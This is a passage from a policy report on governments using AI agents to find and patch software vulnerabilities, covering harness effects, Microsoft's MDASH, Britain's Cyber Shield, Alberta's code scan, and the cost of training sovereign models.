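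IANS's *Vulnerability-Finding AI Races Toward Commodity Status* (2026) reports that Jake Williams, a security expert who advises the research firm's clients, tested several models on code he had access to and found at most small differences between them. The British pilot's results were consistent with this finding. In Team Atlanta's patching test, however, the choice of model mattered more than the software around it. These results suggest that a good harness makes up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage in finding ordinary flaws in available source code, but for less of it in writing patches or building long attacks.

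Attackers can use a good harness too. Suppose a weaker model finds 40 flaws alone and 60 with a harness, while a stronger model finds 60 alone and 75 with the same harness. A defender using the weaker model with the harness matches an attacker using the stronger model alone, but an attacker who adds the harness to the stronger model finds 15 more flaws than the defender. A fair comparison would run each model with and without the harness on the same unfamiliar code.

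### Microsoft's MDASH in the government cloud

An agency that doesn't want to build its own harness can use a vendor's. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, uses groups of AI agents to search code for flaws and then check which ones an attacker could exploit. In September 2026, Microsoft offered a preview of MDASH to select agencies and partners in its government cloud (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*).

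A government cloud keeps an agency's code on machines that meet government security rules, apart from those of ordinary customers. Microsoft still runs the machines, so MDASH does not give an agency a government-hosted model in the strict sense. The difference would matter most in a dispute or a cutoff:

| | Vendor's tool in a government cloud | Vendor's model on government machines | Open-weight model on government machines |
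|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | The vendor | The government, though a contract may require it | The government |
| Who decides on updates | Mostly the vendor | The government, if the vendor supplies them | The government, if the developer publishes them |
| Who sees the code | The agency and possibly the cloud operator | The agency | The agency |
| Who provides support | The vendor | The vendor and the agency | The agency or a contractor |

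According to IANS, MDASH is meant to work with models from different companies, though this uses more tokens. If one model supplier became unavailable, Microsoft could send agencies' requests to another model, but the agencies would still depend on Microsoft. MDASH is also a preview, which makes it a weak basis for essential work because Microsoft can still change its terms or features before the full release.

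IANS advises organizations to build their own portable harness so that they can replace a model they lose to export controls, a shutdown or a price rise. Such a harness costs more to build and performs somewhat worse. For an agency with no engineers to maintain one, Microsoft's MDASH may be the better choice in normal times, but that agency would have more trouble in a cutoff because it would have learned to use MDASH without learning how to build a harness.

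### Agents built in Britain and Alberta

Britain intends to build more of the system itself. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents to find and fix flaws. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC first mentioned it in April 2026. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, said in May that it had drawn up a blueprint, and the NCSC published more detailed plans on July 7.

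Cyber Shield would have "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* explains. Each organization would control its own agents, which would exchange information securely with other organizations' agents. If a hospital's agent detected a new attack, for example, it could warn a water company's agent within seconds. Such warnings would be useful even if the agents ran on an older model. Asokan (2026) adds in *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* that Cyber Shield is meant to find flaws in old government systems and coordinate their repair.

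Cyber Shield's agents would be British, but they would probably run on foreign models. The NCSC says it aims to use frontier AI and has asked frontier labs, universities, infrastructure operators and security companies to help, according to SecurityWeek. The most capable models come from American companies, so a US export rule could weaken Cyber Shield unless its agents can also run on models that Britain holds.

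In July the project was still a plan. A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK complained that it had no timeline or budget and that, according to the NCSC, some of the project's abilities still needed significant research. The critic also pointed out that nearly a third of government IT is old. Some infrastructure operators don't know what equipment they have, the critic said, and a better model wouldn't give them an inventory.

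The Canadian province of Alberta had already used its own agents. On July 6, its government said that they had scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours and identified 185 vulnerable systems (Asokan, 2026, *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic's Mythos For Bug Hunting*). The agents used Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The province gave no details of the flaws or how it found them, so the quality of the agents' work can't be judged from these figures.

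A government would find this speed hard to match on its own machines. If lines average 10 tokens, reading every line once takes about 4.7 billion tokens, or about 65,000 a second for 20 hours, which is more than twice Buttercup's average pace in the DARPA final. Alberta may have searched more selectively, but renting its models let it use a vendor's large data centers for a day.

Alberta announced its result less than a week after the United States lifted restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those restrictions did not cover Opus or Sonnet, but a broader directive could have shut down the province's agents.

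### What it would take to train a model

A state could avoid foreign suppliers altogether by training its own model, but computing power is very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so, and companies own much of that. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a state that builds only one large data center would soon fall behind.

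Z.ai's finances give a very rough idea of the cost. CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which many governments could afford to spend each year. However, Z.ai also had investors' money, and it was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026. It had been training language models since 2021, and a ministry starting in 2026 would have to compete with AI companies to recruit people with similar experience.

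Training an open-weight model further is probably much cheaper than training a new one from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training, according to the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That training included practice at finding flaws in controlled environments. A state could build such environments from its own software, using old vulnerabilities and their patches as exercises, and get a model trained on code that no outside company has seen.

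Further training may still take a lot of computing power, and the results could disappoint. Team Atlanta's small model, for example, tended to lose earlier skills when it trained on new flaws. Further training also leaves a foreign base model's hidden weaknesses in place unless the exercises happen to remove them. The agency has to repeat the training for each new base model, which adds months to the lag if it won't use the new model until that training is done.

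To defend ordinary infrastructure, a state would usually get more from a downloaded model, a good harness and engineers to fix flaws than from training its own model. Training from scratch makes more sense for a state that already runs an AI project, because it has the machines and the people. Such a state could also use its model to look for flaws in the software the project runs on, without sending any of that software abroad. But if its model were weaker than the ones its attackers use, the attackers could still find flaws that the project had missed.
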